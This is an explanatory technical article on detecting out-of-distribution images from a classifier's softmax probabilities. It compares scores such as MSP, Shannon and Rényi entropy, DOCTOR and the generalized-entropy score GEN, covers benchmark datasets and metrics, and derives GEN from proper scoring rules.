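# Generalized-entropy scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a classifier's softmax probabilities

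## What does it mean to detect out-of-distribution inputs with a trained classifier?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that a trained model has no basis for handling. In image classification, these are usually photographs of things that belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier ought to reject the picture, but a plain classifier will label it as some dish. If a detector catches the selfie, the system can ask a person or give no answer.

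Detectors differ in how much access to the classifier they need. Those that need the least use only the class probabilities it outputs. GEN, the generalized-entropy score that Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) proposed, is one of these.

### From image to class name

Take a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. An image enters as pixel values, and the network's layers turn it into a list of numbers called features, the activations of the last layer but one. In ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, the list has 768 entries. A final linear layer then computes one raw score per class from the features h:

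z = Wh + b

These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / sum_k exp(z_k)

Every p_j is positive and together they sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

Suppose a classifier has three classes: dog, cat and truck. For a photograph of a dog, it computes logits of 6, 2 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. For a photograph of a bicycle, it computes logits of 1, 1 and 2, which give 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576. The classifier therefore labels the bicycle a truck. It has to choose one of its three classes, because their probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows and none of them stands for "something else". Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write the output as a distribution over the known classes *given* that the image belongs to one of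 them. Judging whether it does belong requires a separate number. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, give the example of a model that may confidently classify a crab as "clapping", although it was trained on nothing crab-like.

Still, the bicycle's top probability is much lower than the dog's, and the way classifiers are trained gives a reason to expect this. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for an image of class y, and it reaches zero only when p_y is 1. Training therefore pushes predictions toward being "one-hot", with almost all the probability on one class. Liu and colleagues argue that test images close to the training data should then get confident predictions, so low confidence hints that an image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this idea in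 the simplest detector, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but warned that the number is a misleading measure of confidence on its own.

This argument covers only familiar images, and training does not constrain the classifier's predictions for unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this objection with the example of a classifier trained on cars and trucks, which has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Uncertainty about which known label fits is different from novelty, so how well it indicates novelty has to be tested experimentally.

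### New classes and new conditions

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under *semantic shift*, the image shows a new class, such as a bicycle when a driving system's training classes did not include bicycles. Under *covariate shift*, the class is known but the image looks different, as when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so they can also occur together, as they would if the driving system met the bicycle at night after training only on daytime pictures.

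The scores discussed here are meant to detect semantic shift, which Liu and colleagues state as their setting. In the standard benchmarks, a blurry image of a dog still counts as a dog, so the classifier should label it correctly rather than reject it. However, a probability-based score cannot distinguish blur from a new class, because either may lower the classifier's confidence.

People also need a rule for deciding whether a single image is OOD. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a strict rule that counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background. A street scene with an unknown animal in front and a lamp from a known class behind it is therefore not OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more mathematical definition, in which OOD data fall almost entirely into regions where the training distribution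 has practically no probability. This definition is cleaner in theory, but nobody can check it by looking at an image, so test sets are built using the object rule or something close to it.

### Score and threshold

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold τ. It accepts an input x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The scores considered here are *post-hoc*, meaning they are computed from a trained network without retraining it. A higher score here always means the input is more ID-like. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which reverses the inequality.

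Choosing τ requires only ID images. One runs the classifier on images of known classes held out from training, sorts their scores, and sets τ so that a chosen share, typically 95% according to Wang and colleagues, lies at or above it. With 5,000 held-out images and a 95% share, τ is the 251st lowest score, and the detector wrongly flags the 250 images below it as OOD.

This calculation uses no OOD images, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. But it fixes only the rate of false alarms, and only as long as later ID images resemble the held-out ones. Testing is needed to find out how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

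### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a score gives six ID images and four OOD images these values:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.90, 0.72, 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.88, 0.55, 0.35, 0.20 |

AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. The six ID images and four OOD images form 24 pairs. Four ID images score above the OOD image at 0.88, five score above the one at 0.55, and all six score above each of the remaining two, so the ID image scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, or 87.5%. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as τ decreases. The area under this curve equals the fraction of pairs in which the ID image scores higher, with ties counting half.

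FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted at a single threshold, the τ that accepts 95% of the ID images. Lower is better. With just six ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so τ is 0.40. The OOD images at 0.88 and 0.55 pass, so FPR95 is 50%.

AUROC and FPR95 can change quite differently. If the weakest ID image had scored 0.60 instead of 0.40, AUROC would rise to 22 pairs out of 24, or 91.7%, while FPR95 would halve to 25%. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. The metrics also diverge on full-size test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1K* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result from 21 detectors for each metric and test set, using a strong classifier, EVA02-L. The best FPR95 was 48.2% and the best AUROC 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, an older set, compared with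 65.0% and 84.2% on the paper's new set. The new set is therefore much harder by FPR95 but slightly easier by AUROC.

Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, define OOD as the positive class. This leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR95 becomes the share of *ID* images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the toy scores that is two out of six, or 33%, so FPR95 values from the two conventions are not comparable.

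Neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use, but their rarity affects what fraction of alarms are false. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50%, set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, flags 50 OOD inputs and 495 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

### What the test sets contain

Most large-scale tests use the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K as the ID data. Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 of these for tuning and test on the other 45,000. The OOD data often come from the same six datasets.

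Wang and colleagues built *OpenImage-O* by filtering 125,436 Flickr images that were gathered without a list of class names. Labellers compared each image with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier rated most likely, and an image entered the set only if at least two labellers agreed that it fitted none of them. *Textures* contains close-ups and objects showing patterns such as stripes. Wang and colleagues drop four of its 47 patterns because they coincide with ImageNet classes, as "honeycombed" does with "honeycomb". The *iNaturalist* set contains photographs of plants from 110 species.

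The other three are harder by design. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced *ImageNet-O* in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They took images from the larger ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 known classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 network still assigned to a known class with high confidence. A T-Rex is a typical example, since triceratops is a known class. The filter was in effect the MSP of one network, so the set is biased against MSP and probably against similar scores. Vaze and colleagues built *SSB-hard*, the hard half of the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, from classes that lie close to the 1,000 known ones in ImageNet's tree of concepts. Bitterwolf and colleagues built *NINCO* ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to address flaws in the earlier sets. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed, or might have shown, a known object.

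They also inspected 400 random images from each of the older sets. The table gives the share in which they found an object from a known class, excluding unclear images. The last column gives Zhang and colleagues' grouping.

| OOD set | Images | Images showing a known class | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 4.9% | far |
| Textures | 5,640 (5,160 without the four patterns) | 25.6% (20.0%) | far |
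| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 2.5% | far |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 20.2% | not included |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 41.6% | near |
| NINCO | 5,879 | removed by hand | near |

The contamination distorts benchmark results. When a classifier correctly recognises a known object in a supposedly OOD image, the benchmark counts its confidence as an error. If the contaminated images in SSB-hard scored like ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40%. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 33.1% there with the best detector on EVA02-L, so that detector must have rejected some images that do contain known objects, and the benchmark counted those rejections as correct. Differences of a few points on SSB-hard, Textures or ImageNet-O are therefore less trustworthy than the same differences on NINCO or iNaturalist.

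The ID data also contains errors. An earlier relabelling project, ReImageNet, left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without any of the 1,000 labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked these images and confirmed that 655 show something outside the known classes. Those 655 images make up Fi-ImageNet-1K. They are only 1.3% of the validation set, too few to change the older results much.

Small test sets also add sampling noise. With the threshold fixed, the standard error of an FPR95 measured on n OOD images is at most 1/(2√n). This bound is 1.1 percentage points for the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O and about 0.7 for NINCO. The choice of classes adds a larger uncertainty, which no formula covers. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that we can't draw a random sample from all the concepts that might turn up in use, so the "random OOD input" in the definition of AUROC is a random image from one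 particular collection.

"Near" and "far" describe how hard the OOD images are to separate from the known classes, but their meaning has changed. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD data differed from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also differed visibly in style, as handwritten digits differ from photographs. In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues kept a grouping by content for small datasets. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that "near" has no obvious meaning, they grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This put OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, which the 2022 version had not listed as far-OOD, in the far group. A nearest-neighbour detector on a ResNet-50 reaches an AUROC of 71.1% on the near group and 90.2% on the far group. The sorting was bound to produce a gap in that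 direction, so "near-OOD" on ImageNet is best read as the sets on which detectors do worse, not necessarily those whose images look more like the known classes.

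## Which scores need only the class probabilities?

A probability-only score uses only the classifier's probability vector p. All such scores measure how concentrated p is. A vector with nearly all its probability on one class counts as ID-like and an evenly spread one as OOD-like. The scores differ in how they measure concentration, but they rank many pairs of vectors the same way.

### The formulas

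The maximum softmax probability is the simplest score:

MSP(p) = max_j p_j

It ignores how the other classes share the remaining probability. Shannon entropy uses every entry:

H(p) = −sum_j p_j log p_j

A class with zero probability contributes nothing to the entropy H(p), which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. H is 0 for a one-hot vector and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. Entropy is high for uncertain predictions, so the score is −H(p), and a higher score still means a more ID-like input.

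The sum of squared probabilities, sum_j p_j², is the chance that two labels drawn independently from p are the same. Its negative logarithm is the collision entropy. Taking a logarithm does not change the ranking of the images, so the sum of squares and the negated collision entropy have the same AUROC and FPR95.

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) derives the sum of squares from the probability that a random guess is wrong. If the guessed class and the true class are drawn independently from p, the guess is wrong with probability sum_j p_j(1 − p_j), which equals 1 − sum_j p_j². DOCTOR rejects a prediction when the ratio of this probability to the sum of squares is too large, which is equivalent to rejecting it when the sum of squares falls below a threshold.

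DOCTOR is designed to detect a classifier's mistakes, whatever their cause, and OOD detection is a secondary use. Granese and colleagues prove bounds on the true error probability, with a slack term that grows as the classifier's probabilities get further from the true ones. An image of an unknown class has no true probabilities over the known classes, so the bounds do not cover it. DOCTOR's variant D_β thresholds (1 − MSP)/MSP, so it ranks images exactly as MSP does.

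Rényi entropy places these measures on one scale. For a positive order α other than 1,

H_α(p) = log(sum_j p_j^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy as its order α approaches 1, is the collision entropy at α = 2, and approaches −log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as α approaches infinity. Lower orders give small probabilities more influence. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses orders between 0 and 1 and sums over only the M largest probabilities.

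They also include guessing entropy. With the probabilities sorted so that p_(1) is the largest, it is

sum_k k·p_(k)

This is the expected number of guesses needed to find the right class when someone tries the classes from most to least probable. It is 1 for a one-hot vector and (C + 1)/2 when all C classes are equally likely.

A score can also measure how far p is from the uniform vector u, whose entries are all 1/C. Such a score is often an entropy in another form. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from u is log C − H(p), and the squared Euclidean distance is sum_j p_j² − 1/C. Because log C and 1/C are constants, these two scores rank images in the same order as −H(p) and sum_j p_j², respectively.

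Liu and colleagues show that this holds for any generalized entropy G, meaning a concave function of p that treats all classes alike (they also assume it is differentiable). They measure distance with the Bregman divergence, the gap between G and its tangent plane at u:

D(p, u) = G(u) + (p − u)·∇G(u) − G(p)

Because G treats all classes alike, the entries of the gradient ∇G(u) are all equal. The entries of p − u sum to zero, so the term ∇G(u)·(p − u) is zero and D(p, u) equals −G(p) plus a constant. Some other distances do not reduce to an entropy. For example, the L1 distance, sum_j |p_j − 1/C|, ranks inputs differently.

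GEN belongs to this family too. It adds up p_j^γ(1 − p_j)^γ over the largest probabilities and negates the sum. With γ = 1 and every class included, the sum would equal the error probability in DOCTOR, but GEN's default γ is 0.1.

### What other detectors need

Liu and colleagues motivate GEN by noting that commercial classifiers are often black boxes and that their training data is probably confidential. A user can submit an image and get probabilities back, but can't inspect the layers or retrain the classifier. The table below follows Liu and colleagues' comparison of detectors.

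| Detector | Network quantities used | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, Shannon entropy, GEN | probabilities | none |
| MaxLogit, energy | logits | none |
| GradNorm | features, probabilities | none |
| ODIN | probabilities | gradients with respect to the image |
| ReAct | features | a clipping level from training data |
| KL Matching | probabilities | an average probability vector per class, from training data |
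| Mahalanobis | features | class means and a covariance matrix, from labelled training data |
| ViM | features, logits | a subspace and a scaling factor, from training data |

Before scoring an image, ODIN computes the gradient of log MSP with respect to the pixels and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises MSP. It then runs the network again on the modified image and divides the logits by a temperature. An interface that returns only probabilities doesn't provide the gradient ODIN needs.

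The extra passes through the network also take time. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, timed a small DenseNet, a convolutional network, on a CPU. Classifying and scoring an image took 18.1 milliseconds with MSP and 19.4 with Shannon entropy, while modifying the input alone took 242.4. The gap was smaller on a GPU, where the same steps took 11.6, 13.0 and 39.2 milliseconds.

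Gradients can improve detection, though. Granese and colleagues ran DOCTOR on probabilities alone and then with inputs modified using gradients, setting the threshold to catch 95% of the classifier's mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, modifying the inputs lowered the share of correct predictions that DOCTOR wrongly rejected from 17.9% to 13.9%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, the share fell only from 38.6% to 36.6%. These figures are for misclassified images of known classes, so they are only indirect evidence of how much worse an OOD detector performs without gradients.

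ReAct, the Mahalanobis detector and ViM all use the classifier's features, so they cannot run on a classifier that returns only probabilities. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed level and recomputes the logits, which also requires access to the last layer. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean, allowing for how the training features vary. ViM combines the energy score with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

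KL Matching is a borderline case. Its score is the negative of the smallest KL divergence between p and a set of stored average vectors, one per class. Liu and colleagues list it as needing training data, but a user could estimate the averages by sending other ID images through the interface. With 1,000 classes this takes many images, since a held-out set of 5,000 would give only about five per class.

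### What the user still has to supply

A score that uses only the class probabilities still needs held-out in-distribution images to set its threshold. Granese and colleagues call this requirement the most important obstacle to using DOCTOR, because collecting the images can be too expensive.

Relying on ID images alone can hide a score's failure to detect OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained a small network on just 500 handwritten digits and tested it on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Shannon entropy had an AUROC of 14.5%, far below chance, so the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar characters than about the digits. A threshold set on held-out digits would still have accepted 95% of digits and given no sign of this failure.

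The interface also has to return enough of the class probabilities. MSP needs only the largest probability, while the full Shannon entropy needs all C. Rounding to three decimals turns every probability below 0.0005 into zero, which matters most for scores that weight small probabilities heavily.

MSP, Shannon entropy, the sum of squares and guessing entropy have no settings. Rényi entropy has its order α, GEN has γ and M, and any of the scores can be combined with a temperature T. Temperature can be applied using only the probabilities, because raising every p_j to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same vector as dividing the logits by T before softmax. Granese and colleagues left T at 1 for three text classifiers because they had only the softmax output, but they could have varied it.

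Choosing the settings is harder, because the obvious way is to try them on OOD examples, as the original ODIN did to tune its temperature. Macêdo and colleagues object that this fits the detector to one kind of OOD input and makes its performance look better than it will be in use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tune on ID images only, choosing the values that best separate the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. This avoids the problem but requires labelled images, and the best settings for finding mistakes may not be the best for finding new classes. A fixed default, such as GEN's γ = 0.1, needs no tuning data, but it may suit some classifiers better than others.

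### Two vectors that the scores rank differently

Take a classifier with four classes and two predictions:

a = (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0)

b = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

In a, two classes share all the probability. In b, the top class has a larger lead over the next class, but the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. For the entropies in this table, a lower value means the input looks more in-distribution.

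| Measure | a | b | More ID-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.6 | 0.7 | b |
| Rényi entropy, α = 3 | 0.636 | 0.531 | b |
| Sum of squares | 0.52 | 0.52 | tie |
| Collision entropy (α = 2) | 0.654 | 0.654 | tie |
| Shannon entropy (α = 1) | 0.673 | 0.940 | a |
| Rényi entropy, α = 0.5 | 0.683 | 1.159 | a |
| Guessing entropy | 1.4 | 1.6 | a |
| L1 distance from uniform | 1.0 | 0.9 | a |

In the Rényi rows, the ranking of these two vectors changes at order 2, with *a* more ID-like at every lower order and *b* at every higher order. The largest probability dominates at high orders, and *b*'s is larger. At low orders, *b*'s three probabilities of 0.1 have a large effect and make it less ID-like.

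Which ranking is better is an empirical question. A photograph of a known dog breed that closely resembles another known breed could produce a vector like a, and a detector should accept it. But a photograph of an unknown breed halfway between the two could produce the same vector. Shannon entropy is the better score if OOD images more often spread their probability over several classes than split it between two, and MSP is better if the reverse is true.

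### When the scores must agree

With two classes, each score depends only on the larger probability, m, and moves in one direction as m rises, so all the scores rank images identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. MSP is m, the sum of squares is 1 − 2m(1 − m), guessing entropy is 2 − m, and the L1 distance from uniform is 2m − 1. Shannon entropy, Rényi entropy and GEN's sum over both classes all fall as m rises from 0.5 to 1.

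With more classes, the scores still agree on any pair of vectors in which one majorizes the other. A vector p majorizes q if, with both sorted from largest to smallest, every running total of p is at least as large as the corresponding total of q. The probabilities in q are then more evenly spread than those in p.

For example, the running totals of c = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1. Those of d = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. None of d's totals is larger than the corresponding total of c, so c majorizes d.

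Any entropy that is strictly concave and treats all classes alike is higher for d than for c, because moving 0.1 from the first class of c to the last gives d. A transfer from a larger entry to a smaller one, if it narrows the gap between them, produces a weighted average of the original vector and a copy with the two entries swapped. The copy has the same entropy as the original because the function treats classes alike. Strict concavity means that the entropy of a weighted average of two different vectors is higher than the weighted average of their entropies, so the transfer raises the entropy. Whenever one vector majorizes another, a series of such transfers turns the first into the second, apart from the order of the classes.

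This covers Shannon entropy, the error probability in DOCTOR, and GEN when it sums over all classes. Rényi entropy is not always concave for orders above 1, but it gives the same ranking at any positive order because it ranks vectors by the sum of p_j^α. Guessing entropy also gives the same ranking because it equals C minus the sum of the first C − 1 running totals. MSP never gives the opposite ranking on such a pair, but it can tie. For example, it is 0.6 for both (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), although the second has the higher Shannon entropy.

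The entropies can therefore disagree only when neither vector majorizes the other. This is the case for a, whose running totals are 0.6, 1, 1, 1, and b, whose running totals are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1. The first total is larger for b and the next two are larger for a. With C classes, agreement is guaranteed only if one vector's first C − 1 running totals are all at least as large as the other's, so more classes leave more room for disagreement.

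Two scores can differ in AUROC only if they order some pairs of ID and OOD images differently. Even then, their AUROCs may be nearly equal if each score orders about half of those pairs correctly.

### Entropy against MSP with few classes

Replacing MSP with an entropy makes little difference when the classifier has few classes. Macêdo and colleagues compared Shannon entropy with MSP on DenseNet and ResNet networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, SVHN, or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They tested each network on three OOD sets and averaged the results over five training runs. The table gives the range of the change across the six combinations of network and OOD set.

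| Known classes | Change in AUROC (points) | Fall in FPR95 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10 classes) | −0.2 to +0.5 | 0.4 to 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | +0.3 to +0.7 | 1.0 to 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | +1.4 to +2.0 | 2.1 to 5.6 |

Macêdo and colleagues concluded that entropy is not significantly better than MSP on ordinary, overconfident networks, and proposed a training loss that raises the entropy of the predictions. Their experiments are from 2020 and use small networks, so they are mainly of historical interest.

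A more recent comparison on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) compared their new training loss, GenCE, with five others. They evaluated both Shannon entropy and MSP on every trained network, using CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data, and averaged the AUROCs over five runs.

| Training loss | Near-OOD: entropy / MSP | Far-OOD: entropy / MSP |
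|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.24 / 86.06 | 88.40 / 88.16 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 86.60 / 86.40 | 90.41 / 90.00 |
| Focal loss | 86.36 / 86.14 | 87.57 / 87.31 |
| Mean absolute error | 86.18 / 86.03 | 91.61 / 91.34 |
| Brier loss | 86.79 / 86.56 | 93.84 / 93.33 |
| GenCE | 87.22 / 86.98 | 94.87 / 94.33 |

Entropy is ahead in all twelve comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.24 points on near-OOD data and by 0.24 to 0.54 on far-OOD data. The choice of training loss matters far more, changing the far-OOD result by as much as 7.3 points. Entropy's advantage stayed small even though Zhan and colleagues trained all the networks with MixUp and CutMix, which blend pairs of training images and their labels. Such training discourages one-hot predictions and so might have been expected to help entropy.

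DOCTOR's sum of squared probabilities does little or no better than MSP. When Granese and colleagues used only the probabilities to detect misclassified images, DOCTOR's AUROC was 94.0% on CIFAR-10, against 93.8% for MSP, and 87.0% on CIFAR-100, against 86.9%. The two tied on SVHN and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

They report larger gains on text, up to 2.3 points for Amazon fashion reviews. These are doubtful because they report exactly the same gains for D_β, which ranks inputs in the same order as MSP and so must have the same AUROC. On CIFAR-10, they give D_β an AUROC of 68.5%, 25 points below MSP's. Some detail of the calculation, perhaps too coarse a set of thresholds, must have caused the differences between D_β and MSP.

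There is a simple reason why entropy and MSP stay so close when classes are few. Let m be the MSP, let h(m) be the entropy of the two-way split between m and 1 − m, and let r be the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to sum to one. Then

H(p) = h(m) + (1 − m)·H(r)

Once m is fixed, only the last term can vary, and it lies between 0 and (1 − m)·log(C − 1). For a prediction with m = 0.9, Shannon entropy is between 0.325 and 0.545 nats with ten classes, and between 0.325 and 0.785 nats with 100 classes. At m = 0.99 with ten classes, the range shrinks to between 0.056 and 0.078 nats, so entropy adds little to MSP for confident ten-class predictions.

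This fits the larger gains on CIFAR-100, although the number of classes is not the only difference. Macêdo and colleagues' DenseNet correctly classified 95.4% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 77.5% of CIFAR-100 ones. A less accurate network is likely to make more predictions with a low m, and entropy can also differ more from MSP when m is low.

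## How does the generalized-entropy score work?

GEN measures how far a classifier's probability vector is from the uniform vector, using a distance that is highly sensitive to small probabilities. Liu and colleagues based it on the theory of proper scoring rules, which statisticians developed to judge forecasts such as a 60% chance of rain.

### From penalties to entropies

Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities q for C possible outcomes, and outcome i then happens. A scoring rule sets the penalty, S(i, q). If the outcomes really have probabilities p, the expected penalty is

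S(p, q) = sum_i p_i S(i, q)

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule proper if announcing q = p always minimizes the expected penalty. The forecaster then has no reason to announce anything except the probabilities they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, and the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Announcing those probabilities earns 0.58 on average, while announcing 1 and 0 earns an average of 0.7.

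The generalized entropy of p is the expected penalty of an honest forecast, G(p) = S(p, p). It measures the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. G is always concave because the expected penalty of any fixed forecast q is linear in p, and G(p) is the minimum of these linear functions over all q.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a converse, which makes it possible to choose the entropy first and work back to the rule. (They use rewards instead of penalties, so their entropies are convex and have the opposite sign.) If G is concave and differentiable, the penalty

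S(i, q) = G(q) + ∂_i G(q) − q·∇G(q)

defines a proper rule whose entropy is G. Geometrically, this penalty is the height of G's tangent plane at q, measured above the one-hot vector for outcome i.

The divergence is the extra penalty to expect from announcing q when p is correct:

D(p, q) = S(p, q) − G(p) = G(q) + (p − q)·∇G(q) − G(p)

This is the Bregman divergence again, with any q in place of u. It is never negative, because forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty.

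The table applies these definitions to three well-known rules. The penalties are adapted from Gneiting and Raftery's rewards, and the last column gives the divergence when the forecaster announces the uniform vector u.

| Rule | Penalty if class i occurs | Entropy G(p) | D(p, u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log q_i | Shannon entropy H(p) | log C − H(p) |
| Brier | squared distance from q to the one-hot vector for i | 1 − sum_j p_j² | sum_j p_j² − 1/C |
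| Zero-one | 0 if i is the most probable class in q, otherwise 1 | 1 − max_j p_j | max_j p_j − 1/C |

The zero-one rule splits credit equally among classes that tie for most probable. A forecaster who predicts the uniform distribution u therefore receives a penalty of 1 − 1/C, whichever class is correct.

MSP, Shannon entropy and the sum of squares thus all measure how much a forecaster would gain by announcing p instead of u if p were correct, but they use different penalties. MSP uses the zero-one penalty, which depends only on which class has the highest probability, so it ignores how the other classes share the remaining probability. The zero-one penalty's entropy has corners where the top class changes, so Gneiting and Raftery do not count its divergence as a Bregman distance.

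### Why distance from uniform is a negated entropy

Every divergence in the last column of the table is a constant minus the entropy, as it is for any G that treats all classes alike. In the forecasting view, this is because a forecaster who announces u receives the same penalty whichever class occurs, so D(p, u) varies between images only through −G(p).

The score depends on the reference vector and the direction of the divergence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that a divergence need not be symmetric in its two arguments. Liu and colleagues mention distance to a one-hot vector as another way to measure confidence. With the logarithmic rule, the divergence D(e, p) from the one-hot vector e for class k is −log p_k. This is smallest for the top class, so the distance to the nearest one-hot vector is −log MSP, which ranks inputs by confidence in the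 same order as MSP.

### The family G_γ

Any concave function that treats all classes alike would fit this derivation. Liu and colleagues chose the family

G_γ(p) = sum_j p_j^γ (1 − p_j)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. Each class contributes one term, g(p) = [p(1 − p)]^γ. The term is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. For γ up to 1 each term is concave, so the sum is too. Dawid and Musio describe the general recipe, in which any concave function of a single probability, added up over the classes, is the entropy of a proper scoring rule.

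With γ = 1, the sum is 1 − sum_j p_j², which is both the entropy of the Brier rule and the error probability in DOCTOR.

The member with γ = 1/2 comes from boosting, a method that trains many simple classifiers in sequence and adds their outputs into a single number F. The sign of F decides between two classes. Boosting can be understood as minimizing the exponential loss, which is e^(−F) for an example of class 1 and e^F for an example of class 0. If class 1 has probability η, the expected loss is

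η e^(−F) + (1 − η) e^F

The expected exponential loss is smallest at F = ½ log(η/(1 − η)), where it equals 2√(η(1 − η)), which is G_1/2 for the two-class vector (η, 1 − η). Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, used this formula for F to rewrite the exponential loss as a proper scoring rule. If q is the predicted probability of class 1, the penalty is √((1 − q)/q) when class 1 occurs and √(q/(1 − q)) when class 0 occurs. With C > 2 classes, G_1/2 is half the sum of the C two-class entropies obtained by comparing each class with all the others combined.

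GEN's default of γ = 0.1 has no such origin. Liu and colleagues chose it by experiment.

### Why a small γ makes the score sensitive

The sensitivity comes from the curvature of g, which is

−g''(p) = γ [p(1 − p)]^(γ−2) [(1 − γ)(1 − 2p)² + 2p(1 − p)]

With γ = 1, the second derivative of g has magnitude 2 at every p. With γ below 1, its factor [p(1 − p)]^(γ−2) grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so g rises almost vertically from zero and soon flattens out. For small p, g is close to p^γ, so with γ = 0.1 a thousandfold increase in p about doubles g.

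The table gives the contribution of a single class to each entropy.

| Probability of the class | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Shannon, −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000014 |
| 0.0001 | 0.398 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.630 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.347 |

At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million contributes more than a quarter as much as a class with a probability of one half, whereas at γ = 1 it contributes almost nothing. Because g is symmetric, a top probability of 0.99 contributes 0.630 at γ = 0.1, the same as a probability of 0.01.

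Buja and colleagues give curvature a concrete meaning for two classes. They show that every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of simple yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold. One decision might be to act if the probability of class 1 exceeds 0.5, another to act if it exceeds 0.01. The weight on each threshold is proportional to the curvature of the entropy there. The weight at 0.01, compared with the weight at 0.5, is:

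- equal for γ = 1
- 25 times as large for Shannon entropy
- 127 times as large for γ = 0.5
- 816 times as large for γ = 0.1

Buja and colleagues see this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback in a training loss. They write that the logarithmic loss already relies heavily on extreme estimates and that the boosting loss is "even more lopsided". They think boosting most likely succeeds despite its loss. Liu and colleagues, however, want this emphasis because it amplifies small departures from a one-hot prediction.

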